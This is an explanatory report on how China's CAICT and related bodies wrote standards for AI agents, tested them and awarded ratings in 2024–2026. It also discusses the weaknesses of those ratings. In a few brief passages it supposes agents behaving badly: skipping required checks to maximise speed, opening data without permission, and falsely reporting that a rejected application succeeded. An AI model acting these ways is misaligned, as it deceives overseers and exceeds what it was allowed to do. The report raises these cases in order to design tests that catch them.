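# CAICT's evaluations and standards for AI agents, 2024 to 2025

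## How CAICT came to evaluate AI agents

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 中国信息通信研究院) is a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). It writes standards for AI products together with companies, then tests products against those standards and rates them. In 2024 and 2025, CAICT extended this work from large models, which answer a user's prompts, to AI agents, which use a large model to carry out tasks in other software. Firms take part voluntarily, and much of the public information about the ratings comes from the firms that received them.

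### CAICT, its industry alliance and the ministry

In a profile on the website of GSA, an association of mobile-equipment suppliers, CAICT says it was founded in 1957 and calls itself a think tank for the government and a development platform for industry. According to DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018), part of a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, CAICT is subordinate to MIIT and advises companies on standards and technical trials. The ministry also gives it administrative work. Under MIIT's *关于开展2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025), a call for AI projects in industry, applicants had to register by 20 November 2025 on a system that CAICT hosts.

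CAICT and companies draft specifications through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA, 中国人工智能产业发展联盟), an industry body rather than a government department. The alliance's most visible link to MIIT is CAICT, which runs projects through it. Two of these projects appear in CAICT's 2024 AI Development Report (*人工智能发展报告*). In December 2023, CAICT used the alliance to start a committee on safety governance. In April 2024, it did the same to launch AI Safety Benchmark, a test of large models with more than 500,000 inputs and over 80 attack templates. By August 2024, CAICT had run the benchmark on 25 Chinese and foreign models.

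### How a Trustworthy AI evaluation runs

CAICT's ratings come from a family of assessments called Trustworthy AI evaluation (可信AI评估, which some companies translate as "Trusted AI"). CAICT and a group of companies first draft a standard that lists what a type of product should be able to do and how to check it. CAICT then invites firms to submit products, tests those submitted, and awards each a level. The highest level companies have reported is 4+.

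CAICT ties these invitations to government policy. When it opened a first batch of assessments for AI marketing and customer-service platforms in 2026, its notice began with the State Council's "AI+" policy of August 2025, then cited new guidance on agents from MIIT and two other central agencies. The evaluation remains voluntary, whereas a firm that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must file the service with the state. Firms had filed more than 190 services by July 2024, according to Zhang (2024) in *China Electronics News*.

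CAICT's Institute of Artificial Intelligence launched an evaluation of multimodal large models in January 2025, according to *A First in China*, an announcement by the Chinese AI company SenseTime. These models handle images, video or sound as well as text. More than 60 organisations had drafted the standard for the evaluation, *Technical Requirements and Evaluation Methods for Multimodal Foundation Models*. The test has four modules (core capabilities, comprehension, generation and specialised testing) and over 30 indicators. SenseTime reported that its SenseNova model received level 4+, the first such rating for any model in China.

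It is hard to tell from this how good the model was, because SenseTime published no score on any indicator, no pass mark and no list of other entrants. It also did not say whether it was one of the 60 organisations behind the standard. It picked out technical strengths, such as converting between kinds of media, as well as industry coverage and ease of use, which are closer to a buyer's concerns. It reported nothing about safety, although the scheme's name includes the word "trusted".

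### Why a model test does not test an agent

*企业级智能体技术与应用研究报告* (2026), a report on agents in companies by CAICT and the Chinese security firm 360, defines an agent (智能体) as a system that perceives its environment and uses tools to act towards a particular goal. An agent is built on a large model and adds planning, memory and the ability to call other software.

CAICT and Peking University's *政务智能体发展研究报告* (2025), on agents in government, gives nearly the same definition and traces the idea to Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*. It adds that an agent works without outside intervention, interacts with its surroundings, responds when they change, and learns from experience. Older agents followed fixed rules and did not learn, so they could meet only part of this description. CAICT is interested in the newer kind, which runs on a language model. In December 2024, CAICT described a model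 alone as having "a brain but no hands".

The difference matters for testing because an answer is only one part of what an agent produces. CAICT and Peking University give the example of a company that wants to expand its registered scope of business. A model can explain the rules, and an examiner can mark the explanation. An agent would find the policy that applies, check whether the company qualifies, fill in the application and list the documents. Each step depends on the one before, and the agent's final message may read well even if the agent used the wrong company's record at the start. Small error rates also compound. If each of ten steps independently succeeds 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds only about 60% of the time.

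Grading only the final text also misses what the agent did along the way, such as whether it opened data without permission or repeated a step until someone stopped it. CAICT and 360 therefore want tests of how an agent behaves in open and changing conditions, as well as the usual software check that a function works. They ask for test sets that include both typical and unusual cases, a cap on the number of steps in a task, and a cut-off when a subtask runs too long.

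An agent can give correct answers and still be unable to complete a task because of the environment it runs in. Chinese government bodies keep their internal networks physically separate from the internet, and most government agents run on the internet side, where the public can reach them. CAICT and Peking University point out that such an agent may correctly tell a resident which documents they need for household registration, but it cannot look up the records on the internal network, so a member of staff has to step in.

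Conversely, a weaker model can do well inside a good agent. According to CAICT, GPT-3.5 solved 48.0% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and GPT-4 solved 67.0% when each worked without examples. With an agent workflow, which splits a task into steps and revises the result over several rounds, GPT-3.5 overtook GPT-4. CAICT gave no source for these figures and no exact score for GPT-3.5 with the workflow, and both models are long out of date. Still, the comparison supports the view that a rating of the underlying model is not enough to determine how well an agent will perform with it.

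### CAICT's research on agents

The AI Development Report of December 2024, which CAICT wrote alone, already described agents as the main way to put large models to productive use, and it listed building them as one of six steps for a company adopting such models. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告* (2026), its review of the AI industry in 2025, took the same view and gave agents a longer section. The two reports devoted entirely to agents had outside co-authors. CAICT's Tai'er Terminal Laboratory wrote the government report with Peking University's public policy research centre in December 2025, and its Institute of Artificial Intelligence wrote the enterprise report with 360 in June 2026. CAICT had begun assessing agents before these later reports came out, so they mostly explain the programme rather than having led to it.

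#### Definitions and designs

CAICT and Peking University define a government agent as an AI system, embedded in government and public services, that perceives its environment, decides independently, calls tools and carries out tasks. Their design has six layers. Computing infrastructure is at the bottom, with data and knowledge above it. The third layer is a gateway to outside systems, which uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools. The agent can reach a government database only through this gateway, which checks its permissions and logs every call. Above the gateway are the agent's own abilities, then the coordination of several agents, and finally the applications that officials and the public see. The design is called "six horizontal, two vertical" because operations and security each run through all six layers.

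CAICT and 360 define an enterprise agent as an automated entity that can perceive, decide, act and learn, and that works closely with a company's processes, systems and staff. Their design has three layers. One connects different models and chooses between them, a second adds memory, tools and safeguards, and a third is a platform on which the company builds, uses and manages its agents. The platform supports "L2" workflows, "L3" reasoning agents and "L4" swarms of agents. The labels describe kinds of agent, not CAICT ratings.

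The industry report focuses more on what separates an agent from ordinary automation than on layers. A conventional workflow is dependable but inflexible because it follows a fixed procedure, while an agent can change its plan as it works. CAICT also expects shared protocols to expand what agents can do. MCP gives them access to more tools, and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, lets each agent publish a machine-readable description of its abilities so that other agents can find it.

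#### Problems in deployment

All four reports cover hallucination, where a model produces false content that looks plausible. In 2024 CAICT wrote that developers could not eliminate it, but that cleaner training data, retrieval from outside databases and better handling of long texts would reduce it. A year later, the industry report still listed it as a common fault, along with weakness in complex reasoning. Hallucination is more dangerous when a system can act. CAICT and 360 warn that in finance it could send money to the wrong place or trigger an illegal trade. CAICT and Peking University also worry about smaller errors, because an official text depends on the difference between "may" and "must not", and a slight change in the prompt can produce a contradictory answer to the same question.

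Fragmented data is hard to fix, partly because companies have good reasons to encrypt their data and divide it by access level. An agent therefore sees only pieces of it, which, according to CAICT and 360, makes its judgements less accurate and creates compliance risks. Wider access would help with accuracy, but a faulty or compromised agent could then expose more data. Some of the data is also poor. When CAICT assessed the datasets of several large state-owned enterprises, it found missing details, repetition and material unrelated to the business.

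It is also unclear who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake. If an agent makes an irreversible payment and the money is lost, CAICT and 360 see no clear way to divide responsibility between the user, the developer and the financial institution. In government, responsibility could fall on the developer, the data supplier, the department running the system or the official who signed off. CAICT and Peking University propose that the law should make humans finally responsible and treat agents only as aids to administrative decisions. This is hard to reconcile with their own definition, in which a government agent decides independently. They also expect that an agent told to maximise speed or satisfaction might skip necessary checks, and that agents will handle too many cases, too fast, for people to review them all. If so, an official could be legally responsible for decisions that nobody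 had reviewed.

#### The evidence

CAICT draws some of its evidence from its own measurements. It cites results from its Fangsheng (方升) benchmark to support its claim that agents complete more complex tasks than models alone. The passage includes a chart comparing the two but doesn't describe the tasks, so a reader cannot judge how close they are to real work. CAICT also monitored 11 Chinese platforms that serve the DeepSeek-R1 model and found that the average share of successful calls rose from 87.01% in February 2025 to 99.36% in September. This result is easier to interpret, but it measures how reliably the platforms respond, not whether agents complete their tasks.

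The reports rely on surveys and forecasts by consultancies and software companies for figures on the spread of agents. CAICT and Peking University cite McKinsey's finding that 23% of organisations had deployed agents and another 39% were experimenting with them. They also cite a figure from Salesforce, which sells agents, that 90% of people would use one to deal with public bodies. Their figure for government's share of agent applications in 2024, 14%, comes from an April 2025 report by China Telecom, CAICT and others.

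The claims about benefits rest mostly on case studies by the organisations that built or bought the agents. The government report has 32 of these, which CAICT and the company People's Zhongke (人民中科) collected from applicants. Four of the six companies thanked for supporting the report (Alipay, Epoint, Linewell and a China Telecom company) have their own products or projects among the cases.

The figures are often striking and hard to check. A district enforcement bureau in Beijing reported that its agent cut the time to assess a lead from three hours to five seconds, but gave no error rate. In Shanghai's Baoshan district, the government service centre and Epoint reported 90% accuracy for an assistant that tells people how to complete official procedures. They counted this as a success, although it means that about one answer in ten was wrong. CAICT and Peking University warn that errors in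 this setting can mislead applicants and compromise approvals.

The enterprise report has the same weakness, but more seriously, because 360 co-wrote it and supplied two of its cases. In the first, 360 says agents at an unnamed bank cut loan approval from seven days to three and raised customer satisfaction by 20%. In the second, it says the time to answer a data query in an unnamed city fell from two hours to five minutes, although the description begins with what the city plans to build. Two more vendors supplied figures about their own products. UniDT reported that checks of financial and other reports now take minutes instead of hours or a day, and 94AI reported that its calling agents raised marketing conversion by about 40%. None of the four accounts describes a comparison group or an outside check.

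Despite such cases, CAICT and 360 still advise companies to build their own continuous tests and to measure their agents against CAICT's assessment system, whose framework is in the report. CAICT has an interest in that advice because it runs the assessments.

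## What the agent standards require

CAICT sorts its agent assessments into three layers: platforms for building agents, uses common to most organisations, and uses specific to one industry. It tests products against a numbered series of Chinese standards, and one of its researchers helped edit an international standard with a very similar title.

### CAICT's three-layer framework

The bottom layer covers supporting platforms and tools. In the framework CAICT and 360 published, a development platform should be easy to use, stable, compatible with other software and able to grow. It should also be observable, meaning its operators can see what an agent is doing while it runs.

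The middle layer covers general uses. Every agent in it needs four core capabilities: perception, planning, memory and execution. CAICT adds technical requirements for particular jobs, such as data analysis, customer service, IT operations and marketing.

The top layer covers more than ten fields, including finance, government, cars, office work and phones. Here CAICT looks at how well a product suits its setting, how good its results are (for instance, how accurate and fast its answers are), and how well it connects to an organisation's existing systems.

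A bank's customer-service agent falls under all three layers. The platform layer covers whether staff can trace what the agent did, the general layer covers whether it remembers what the customer told it, and the industry layer covers whether it works with the bank's account system. An agent could do well on one layer and badly on another, so a buyer needs to know which layer a rating covers.

CAICT and 360 recommend the framework for research, assessment and the acceptance of finished systems. It lists topics to cover but is not a test on its own. For example, they name answer accuracy as a measure but set no minimum. The individual standards have to supply such figures.

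### The documented parts of the series

The Chinese series of agent standards is called "Requirements and Assessment Methods". Part 12, on education, has the clearest public record. TAL, a Chinese education company, reported that Part 12 contains more than 20 capability items and that CAICT used it to assess a tutoring product in August 2025. In TAL's English announcement, 智能体 ("agent") is translated as "intelligence", so the standard is called "Educational Intelligence" there.

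Since one part is numbered 12, CAICT presumably planned at least eleven others, but it may not have finished them. The report by CAICT and 360 lists the assessment subjects without part numbers, so it does not show which part covers finance or phones.

A 2024 document, AIIA/PG 0152—2024, may belong to the same series. Its title, 智能体技术要求与评估方法 ("technical requirements and evaluation methods for agents"), is nearly that of the series, and AIIA are the initials of CAICT's industry alliance. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association (2026) cites the document in the bibliography of a draft standard, *人工智能 智能体能力分级与评测方法*, but gives no part number.

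### The international standard, F.748.46

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Its standardization sector, ITU-T, publishes voluntary standards called Recommendations. One of these, F.748.46, covers agents built on large models.

ITU posted the *Proposed new work item on requirements and evaluation methods* (2024) on 4 April 2024. A first draft followed three weeks later, at a meeting in Rennes, according to ITU's *Requirements and evaluation methods of artificial intelligence agents* (2024). ITU's work programme dates the formal registration to 20 June 2024. The responsible study group consented to the text on 24 January 2025, and ITU approved it on 16 March. Under the process ITU used, consent opens a comment period, and a text can pass without a formal vote if no substantial objection remains.

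The Recommendation has international status, but all three members that ITU lists as supporters are Chinese: MIIT, the Nanjing Research Institute of Next-generation Artificial Intelligence, and China Telecom. CAICT is not listed, but its researcher Wang Yuntao was one of the six editors.

According to its contents page, ITU's *Requirements and evaluation methods of artificial intelligence agents* (2025) sets out a framework in Clause 6. Clause 7 has four parts, on perception and cognition, planning, memory, and execution, and Appendix I gives formulas for common indicators. No heading mentions security, which ITU covers in separate work on agents.

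It is unclear whether F.748.46 sorts agents into levels. ITU's 2024 summary said the standard would give guidance on evaluating agents' "capability levels". The summary of the approved text omits this and describes only a framework of requirements and evaluation methods, but ITU's *AI Agents*, an overview of its standards in this area, still refers to "testing/rating methods".

F.748.46 closely resembles CAICT's own series. The titles nearly match, the four capabilities are those of CAICT's middle layer, and Wang worked on the ITU text. The two probably share an origin, but their requirements or formulas may differ. Part 12 also covers a service's privacy and compliance, which have no heading in F.748.46. A CAICT rating alone therefore does not establish that a product meets the ITU standard.

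ITU's overview includes other agent standards that correspond to parts of CAICT's framework:

- F.AIAP covers agent platforms, including how they combine models and manage tools.
- F.RF-CSAIA covers customer-service agents, from questions before a sale to support after it.
- F.SPAIAS covers agents on smartphones and includes evaluation methods.
- F.AAI and F.RF-AIAC-FM cover how agents exchange tasks and work together.
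- F.748.70 covers tools that help programmers write, document and test multimedia software.

Only F.748.70 has a final number. The others have working names, as F.748.46 did before approval (F.TE-AIA), so they are probably still drafts.

### The four capabilities and how to test them

ITU's contents page and summaries name the four capabilities but not the tests for them. Chinese group standards, which come from associations rather than the state, cover the same capabilities in more detail. *基于大模型的智能体应用场景能力要求* (Internet Society of China, 2025) sets requirements for agents in companies. The Shanghai association's draft of November 2025, *智能体评测指标与方法*, describes test methods. Its draft of February 2026 describes levels from L1, an agent that follows single instructions, to L4, an agent that coordinates work with people and other agents. These texts show how a tester could check each capability,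 but they are not evidence of the wording of F.748.46.

#### Perception and cognition

The Internet Society requires an agent to recognise the user's intent, parse specialist language and use earlier turns in the conversation. Under the February draft, an L1 agent reads only plain text and an L2 agent can also handle structured data. L3 adds images and speech, and L4 requires an agent to combine video, sensor readings, tone of voice and text.

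The November draft separates two kinds of perception. Testers use fixed datasets with known answers to check whether an agent can extract facts from documents. They use a sandbox, a controlled environment closed off from real systems, to check whether the agent detects changes around it.

For the company that wants to expand its registered scope of business, misreading one digit of the registration number would lead the agent to the wrong record.

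#### Planning

For planning, the Internet Society requires an agent to turn a goal into steps and put them in a workable order. It only recommends that the agent change its plan when circumstances change, using 宜 ("should") instead of 应 ("shall"), so a product can conform even if it keeps following a plan that no longer works. The February draft is stricter, because an agent must be able to replan to reach L3.

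For planning and reasoning, the November draft recommends fixed tests such as the maths problem sets GSM8K and MATH. These test reasoning, but the problems do not change partway through, so an agent never has to replan. The draft partly makes up for this with sandbox tests of autonomy, which include setting subgoals and adapting when tools change unexpectedly.

In the company's case, an agent with poor planning might complete the whole application before checking whether the company qualifies.

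#### Memory

The Internet Society requires an agent to store and retrieve past interactions. It recommends expiry dates for memories and separate encrypted storage for short-term memory, which covers the last ten turns of a conversation, and long-term memory, such as a user's preferences. In the February draft, an L2 agent keeps the last three turns in memory. An L3 agent stays consistent over more than ten turns and can update or discard what it learned earlier. An L4 agent can share memories between tasks.

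The November draft is weak on testing memory. It gives MMLU, a set of exam questions on academic and professional subjects, as an example of a test for knowledge and memory. MMLU measures what a model learned in training, not whether an agent remembers what a user said an hour ago. A better test would give the agent a correction, then unrelated work, and then a task that depends on the correction. An agent without reliable memory might put a company's old address on a form even though the user had supplied the new one.

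#### Execution

The Internet Society requires an agent to process data, work with files, run system commands and make network requests. The agent must also let a person add information, change the task or interrupt it.

The levels in the February draft differ most clearly in how agents handle tool failures. An L1 agent stops. An L2 agent can choose a suitable tool but cannot handle errors. An L3 agent retries, corrects its inputs or switches to another tool, and it can combine at least five tools. An L4 agent can also find and add new tools.

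The November draft tests tool use in a sandbox that testers can inspect afterwards. For example, if a government website rejected an agent's application form but the agent reported success, testers would find no application in the sandbox.

### From test scores to finished tasks

The formulas in F.748.46 are in an appendix. In ITU-T documents an appendix, unlike an annex, is not an integral part of the Recommendation, so the formulas support the requirements without adding to them. ITU's contents page does not name the indicators that the formulas calculate.

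The Shanghai association gives its scoring formula in full in the February draft:

T = 100 × (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

Here *t* is the agent's score on a test item, *m* is the maximum for that item, and *n* is the number of items. *T* is the percentage of available points the agent earned. To reach a level, the agent must score above a pass mark, which testers set at 80 or higher before the test. Testers should use at least ten items for each requirement. They deduct points for harmful actions such as leaking private data, and can fail an agent outright for breaking the law.

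With a total score, strong results on some items can offset a failure on another. Suppose ten equally weighted items cover the company's application from start to finish. An agent that completes every item except submitting the form scores 90 and passes, even though the company has not applied.

The February draft also sets minimum whole-task success rates of 85% for L2, 95% for L3 and 99% for L4. It describes L1 as below 70%, so a rate between 70% and 85% matches no level. A larger problem is that the pass rule, read literally, makes the success rate one requirement among many, so an agent could miss the 99% target and still reach L4 on its total score.

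Small tests make the highest target hard to verify. If testers used only the minimum of ten items to check the 99% rate, an agent would have to get all ten right. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would pass about 35% of such tests.

High scores for separate components do not guarantee a finished task either, because errors compound. For example, an agent that completes each of ten independent steps with 98% reliability has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of finishing the whole task. To finish 95% of such tasks, it would need about 99.5% reliability at each step.

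The agent would complete more tasks if it could recover from errors. If it noticed half of its failures and retried those steps once, with the same 98% chance of success, it would finish about 90% of the tasks, which is a practical reason to test replanning and error handling. Real steps are not independent, though. One misread number can make every later step wrong, while if failures cluster in a few difficult tasks, more of the others succeed. Testers therefore need to measure whole tasks directly. The November draft includes an end-to-end success rate, along with the time, cost and average number of steps per task.

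### Competing group standards

The Internet Society's standard, T/ISC 0094—2025, is only partly a rival to CAICT's series, because CAICT is listed first among its 15 drafting organisations. Most of the 15 are telecoms or car companies. The Society issued the standard on 26 December 2025, and it took effect a month later.

The standard covers ten kinds of agent, including those for customer service, finance, marketing and human resources. A customer-service agent must recognise a customer's mood and turn the conversation into a work order with an audit log. Unlike F.748.46, the standard has a clause on security, but it is less useful as a test because it has no levels, scoring method or pass mark. It requires "accurate" understanding but sets no threshold for accuracy, and its requirements for reasoning from knowledge and reasoning from dialogue are identical apart from those two terms. Two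 assessors could therefore reach different verdicts on the same product.

The Shanghai association's drafts are more explicit about testing. The Shanghai AI Innovation Centre proposed the November draft, and the association's explanatory note does not list CAICT among the ten drafting organisations. Under the draft, testers may use another AI model as a judge if it is at least as capable in the field as the model behind the agent. They must disclose the judge's possible biases and have people check a sample of its scores. The results are a chart of strengths and weaknesses, a weighted total and a ranking, with no pass mark. The draft's cross-references point to clauses that do not exist.

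The February draft came from a different group, led by the company Kupas (库帕思), according to the association's note. It sets levels and a pass mark, but lets testers adjust the pass mark and the weight of each measure for each agent. This helps buyers with particular needs, but it also means that testers may have judged two L3 agents by very different criteria.

The same level label can mean different things in different schemes. In June 2026, CAICT and Xinhua's website published a safety guide for assistant agents with levels from L1 to L5, as Xinhua (2026) reported in *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布*. L3 in that guide describes protection against attacks, while L3 in the Shanghai draft mainly describes autonomy. Neither corresponds to a level in CAICT's Trustworthy AI evaluation.

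More associations now set standards for agents. The China Software Industry Association (2025) issued *智能体行为安全要求*, on the security of agents' actions, in October 2025. 郭, 单 and colleagues (2026) drafted another standard, on the basic capabilities needed to build an agent.

### Legal force

None of these standards is compulsory in itself. An ITU-T Recommendation becomes binding in a country only if national law adopts it. Chinese group standards are voluntary, and the Shanghai association recommends in the November and February notes that both of its drafts be voluntary. A buyer can still require a supplier to meet any of these standards by contract.

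The Chinese state has issued its own guidance on agents, which is also voluntary. The national standards authorities approved the GB/Z 185—2026 series in June 2026, according to 科技日报's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (2026). The code GB/Z marks national guidance, while GB marks a mandatory national standard. The China Electronics Standardization Institute, another industrial standards body, led the series. It covers how agents identify and find each other, communicate and call tools, so it complements CAICT's performance ratings more than it competes with them.

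| Document | Issuer | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| F.748.46 | ITU | Approved March 2025 | Voluntary unless national law adopts it |
| Agent series, Part 12 | CAICT and companies | In use by August 2025 | Voluntary |
| T/ISC 0094—2025 | Internet Society of China | Issued December 2025 | Voluntary group standard |
| Draft on metrics and methods | Shanghai association | November 2025 | None as a draft; voluntary once issued |
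| Draft on levels and testing | Shanghai association | February 2026 | None as a draft; voluntary once issued |
| GB/Z 185—2026 | National standards authorities | June 2026 | Voluntary national guidance |

The national series still has government support. Xinhua (2026) reported in *工业和信息化部：依托标准牵引智能体技术创新* that MIIT organised more than 70 companies, universities and institutes to help write it. Xinhua counted seven parts, while 科技日报 counted eight. The institute's deputy head, Liu Xiangang, said it would next fill gaps in the standards for auditing agents and for transactions between them.

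## How products are assessed and which firms took part

CAICT's August 2025 test of TAL's tutoring agent is the clearest example of how an agent gets a rating, and it also shows how little a buyer can learn from the rating alone.

### The test of TAL's tutoring agent

TAL entered version 3.0 of Xueersi AI Thinkie 1-on-1, which it describes as an assistant that explains maths problems, literary texts and English grammar step by step, corrects homework, records a pupil's progress and draws up a personal study plan. CAICT's Institute of Artificial Intelligence had written Part 12 of the agent standard with companies that TAL does not name. TAL was among the first to submit an education agent, and its product received a 4+.

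The test was probably short. TAL took part in August, and Xinhua's website reported the news on 20 August, so if testing began that month, it lasted less than three weeks. That is enough time to check whether an agent can mark an exercise, but not whether pupils learn more over a term.

Part 12 has three domains, each with two sub-domains, and TAL names 26 items in all:

| Domain | Sub-domains | Items |
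|---|---|---|
| Capability support | Foundational; advanced | Perception, memory, creative generation, answering questions, carrying out tasks, planning, knowledge enhancement, computational reasoning |
| Scenario richness | In school; out of school | Teaching assistance, learning support, examinations, academic assessment, research support, campus administration, school affairs, online learning platforms, family education, planning for further study, psychological counselling |
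| Application maturity | Service maturity; service security | Response time, universality, balance, knowledge compatibility, personalisation, compliance, privacy |

Four of the eight capability items (perception, memory, planning and carrying out tasks) match the core capabilities in CAICT's general framework. The other four are closer to what a model test would cover. TAL's maths model had already completed such a test, as the company announced in *First to Pass! Highest Rating! Xueersi's MathGPT Completes CAICT's Education LLM Assessment*.

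Suppose a pupil adds ½ and ⅓ and writes ⅖. A model can explain why the answer is ⅚. A tutoring agent should also read the pupil's handwriting, see that the pupil added the numerators and the denominators separately, remember the mistake and set practice on it the following week. TAL does not say whether CAICT tested a sequence like this or each ability separately.

Products score higher in the second domain for covering more scenarios, which include campus administration, school affairs and research support. TAL's description of its one-on-one tutor mentions none of these three, so either the top grade does not require every scenario or the product does more than TAL describes. Parents and schools see the same grade, although a school might care about campus administration and a parent choosing a tutor would not.

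The third domain is harder to interpret because TAL names the items without defining them. "Balance" could mean that the product works equally well in every subject or for different groups of pupils. Only two of the seven items, compliance and privacy, clearly concern security. If all 26 items had equal weight, a product could fail both and still earn 92% of the points. CAICT may give those two more weight or require a pass on each, but TAL did not publish the weights.

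TAL also left out the item scores, the test questions, the pass mark and the number of trials. The number of trials matters because an agent can give different answers to the same question. An agent that marks an exercise correctly 80% of the time has only a 33% chance of marking it correctly five times in a row.

None of the standard's 26 items directly measures learning, although TAL says the standard lets people measure how effective an education agent is in use. A tutor that immediately gave students every answer could do well on response time and answering questions while teaching very little.

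### Agent ratings and similar awards

TAL's result indicates that CAICT held its first round of tests for education agents in about August 2025. The result doesn't show when CAICT first tested other kinds of agents, and CAICT can include a subject in its framework before testing any products in it.

Several CAICT awards from the same period could be mistaken for agent ratings. In December 2024, DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace software, announced that it had received the top grade in the first round of CAICT's Trusted AI Cloud assessment, which covered the AI features of online business software. DingTalk's product may well include agents, but the grade was for the software service as a whole. In September 2025, AsiaInfo, a Chinese software company, passed an assessment of how well suppliers deliver large-model application projects to customers, rather than of any agent it sells.

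For its 2026 customer-service scheme, CAICT took applications until 30 June. The notice gives the clearest account of how a firm enters. The firm fills in an online form, and a CAICT laboratory, CTTL Terminal Labs, runs the assessment. CAICT invited organisations that had built any of a wide range of products, from agent platforms to automated calling systems and call centres. The assessment covers:

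- the platform's technical design and service processes
- its AI functions
- recommendations and marketing
- contact-centre functions
- interfaces with other software
- data security

A joint working group of the China Communications Standards Association and the China Advertising Association developed the standard behind this scheme, T/CCSA 737-2025. CAICT called this the first batch, so a customer-service firm could not have passed this assessment in 2024 or 2025, though it could have passed a different one under the agent series.

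In July 2026, CAICT released its first results on the governance of "internet agents", and the online bank aiBank completed a registration for Orange, its agent platform, according to 中金在线's *从“会回答”走向“会执行”，中信百信银行Orange智能体平台构建企业级安全底座* (2026). Unisound, a Chinese AI company, had two results at a forum that CAICT hosted with the Internet Society of China on 8 July, according to 千龙网's *中国信通院首批智能体评估成果发布，云知声三项成果入选* (2026). They were a security assessment of Shouya Claw (兽牙Claw), an agent that operates a company's other software, and a registration for a tool that checks technical documents.

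The table gives examples and is not a full list of CAICT's results.

| Date | Product | What CAICT assessed | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | DingTalk | AI features in business software | "Advanced", the top grade | The firm: DingTalk |
| Early 2025 | SenseNova | Multimodal model | 4+ | The firm: SenseTime |
| August 2025 | Xueersi AI Thinkie 3.0 | Education agent | 4+ | The firm: TAL |
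| July 2026 | aiBank's Orange | Agent platform | Registration | Press: 中金在线 |
| July 2026 | Unisound's Shouya Claw | Security of an enterprise agent | Pass | Press: 千龙网 |
| July 2026 | Unisound's document checker | Agent application | Registration | Press: 千龙网 |

All of these results come from the firms or from favourable press articles, not from a CAICT publication. Only TAL's result is a grade for an agent from 2024 or 2025. The two registrations did not include a level, so a buyer cannot compare them with a 4+ grade.

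### What firms do in CAICT's projects

A firm can take part in CAICT's work on agents without submitting a product for testing, but publicity often makes such involvement sound like a rating.

Some firms take part by helping to draft standards. At the ITU, Baidu and China Mobile support a planned standard called *Assessment criteria for artificial intelligence agents*. It would provide a benchmark for agents' general capabilities and performance on tasks, and the ITU aims to finish it in January 2028. CAICT, China Telecom, China Mobile and the phone maker Vivo support a separate report, *Security evaluation methods for Artificial Intelligence agent*, due in December 2027. A firm's support for either project means that it wants the work done, but is not evidence about its own agents.

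CAICT also lists nearly 200 firms on its Agent Industry Map 1.0 (智能体产业图谱1.0), which came out on 16 June 2025. The map has the same three layers as CAICT's assessment framework. Its bottom layer is divided into model services, development tools, communication protocols and development platforms. 古 (2025) reported in *三六零首批入选信通院“智能体产业图谱1.0”* that 360, Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent were among the first firms listed under development platforms.

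A listing identifies a firm as making a certain kind of product but does not grade how well the product works. The two are easy to confuse because the layers are the same. 古 moves directly from the map to 360's new search agent, launched five days earlier, and to the 360 founder's forecast that agents could become ten times as big a business as online software. 古 says the listed firms help agents make more accurate decisions, but cites no test of accuracy.

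Firms can also help to build testing facilities. In 2025, CAICT and eight companies released a shared testbed for agents. 360 Tech Engineering's *Inside the New Trustworthy AI Agent Testbed 1.0* presents it as a way to move agents from the laboratory into industry. A company can be a partner in the testbed without its own agents having passed any tests.

Unisound's publicity in 2026 mixed these roles in a single headline. 千龙网 counted three Unisound "results" among CAICT's first agent assessments, but the third was membership of an open-source community that CAICT had started with industry partners, and it involved no product assessment. In 2024, DingTalk similarly announced its grade together with its recognition as a "typical vendor" of AI software.

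### Firms that help write the tests

Companies help write the standards that CAICT uses to judge them, which is the most obvious objection to its ratings. A firm could push for requirements that its product already meets and oppose those it would fail.

CAICT has good reason to involve companies because they know the work. A supplier of banking software knows that a refund has to reach the customer's account and appear correctly in the bank's records. A researcher who had never worked in a bank might test only whether the money arrived. Large drafting groups also make it harder for one company to get its way, and many of the 60 or more organisations behind the multimodal standard presumably compete with each other.

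Competition protects less against interests that all the drafters share. Every company in the group would prefer a standard that current products can pass. That might help explain why Part 12 does not measure learning directly, although the reason may simply be that a proper trial with pupils would be slow and expensive.

The extent of a firm's involvement also matters. A firm that knows the requirements can prepare for them, which is one of the purposes of a standard. But if it also knows the test questions, it can tune its product to them, and a high score then means much less. TAL does not say who wrote the questions for its assessment, or whether it helped to draft Part 12. CAICT could address much of the objection by naming the drafters beside each result and keeping the questions from them.

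CAICT often works with firms whose products it could assess, which could affect its independence. For example, 360 is on the industry map, and CAICT and 360 jointly own the copyright in the enterprise report that recommends CAICT's assessment system. This is not evidence that CAICT has favoured 360 in a test, but a buyer would have reason to ask for the scores behind any high rating 360 received.

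### Unpublished failures and top grades

Firms announce their passes but have an incentive not to disclose failures. This is hard to avoid in a voluntary scheme. If CAICT published every failure, firms with doubtful products would stop entering, and those products most need testing. A private result also lets a firm fix a fault before customers encounter it.

Outsiders cannot tell how hard the test is. When a product has no announced rating, the firm may not have entered, may have failed, or may have received a grade that it did not want to announce. Outsiders also cannot see how many attempts a successful firm needed. A product with a 30% chance of passing each time would have about a 66% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, assuming that the attempts are independent. TAL does not say how many attempts it made. CAICT could publish the number of entrants and the share that passed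 without naming the firms that failed.

It is also unclear how well the top grade separates good products from mediocre ones. TAL's two products, SenseTime's model and DingTalk's software all received it. Firms with lower grades have less reason to publicise them, so these results don't show that CAICT gives most entrants the top grade. But a buyer can't tell from them how demanding the test is.

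How much a 4+ rating shows about an agent's reliability depends on how many unreliable agents also get one. Suppose that half of all tutoring agents are reliable and that every reliable one gets a 4+. If 90% of the unreliable ones also get a 4+, an agent with that rating has a 53% chance of being reliable, up from 50% before the test. If 10% of the unreliable ones get it, the chance is 91%. TAL's announcement is consistent with either case.

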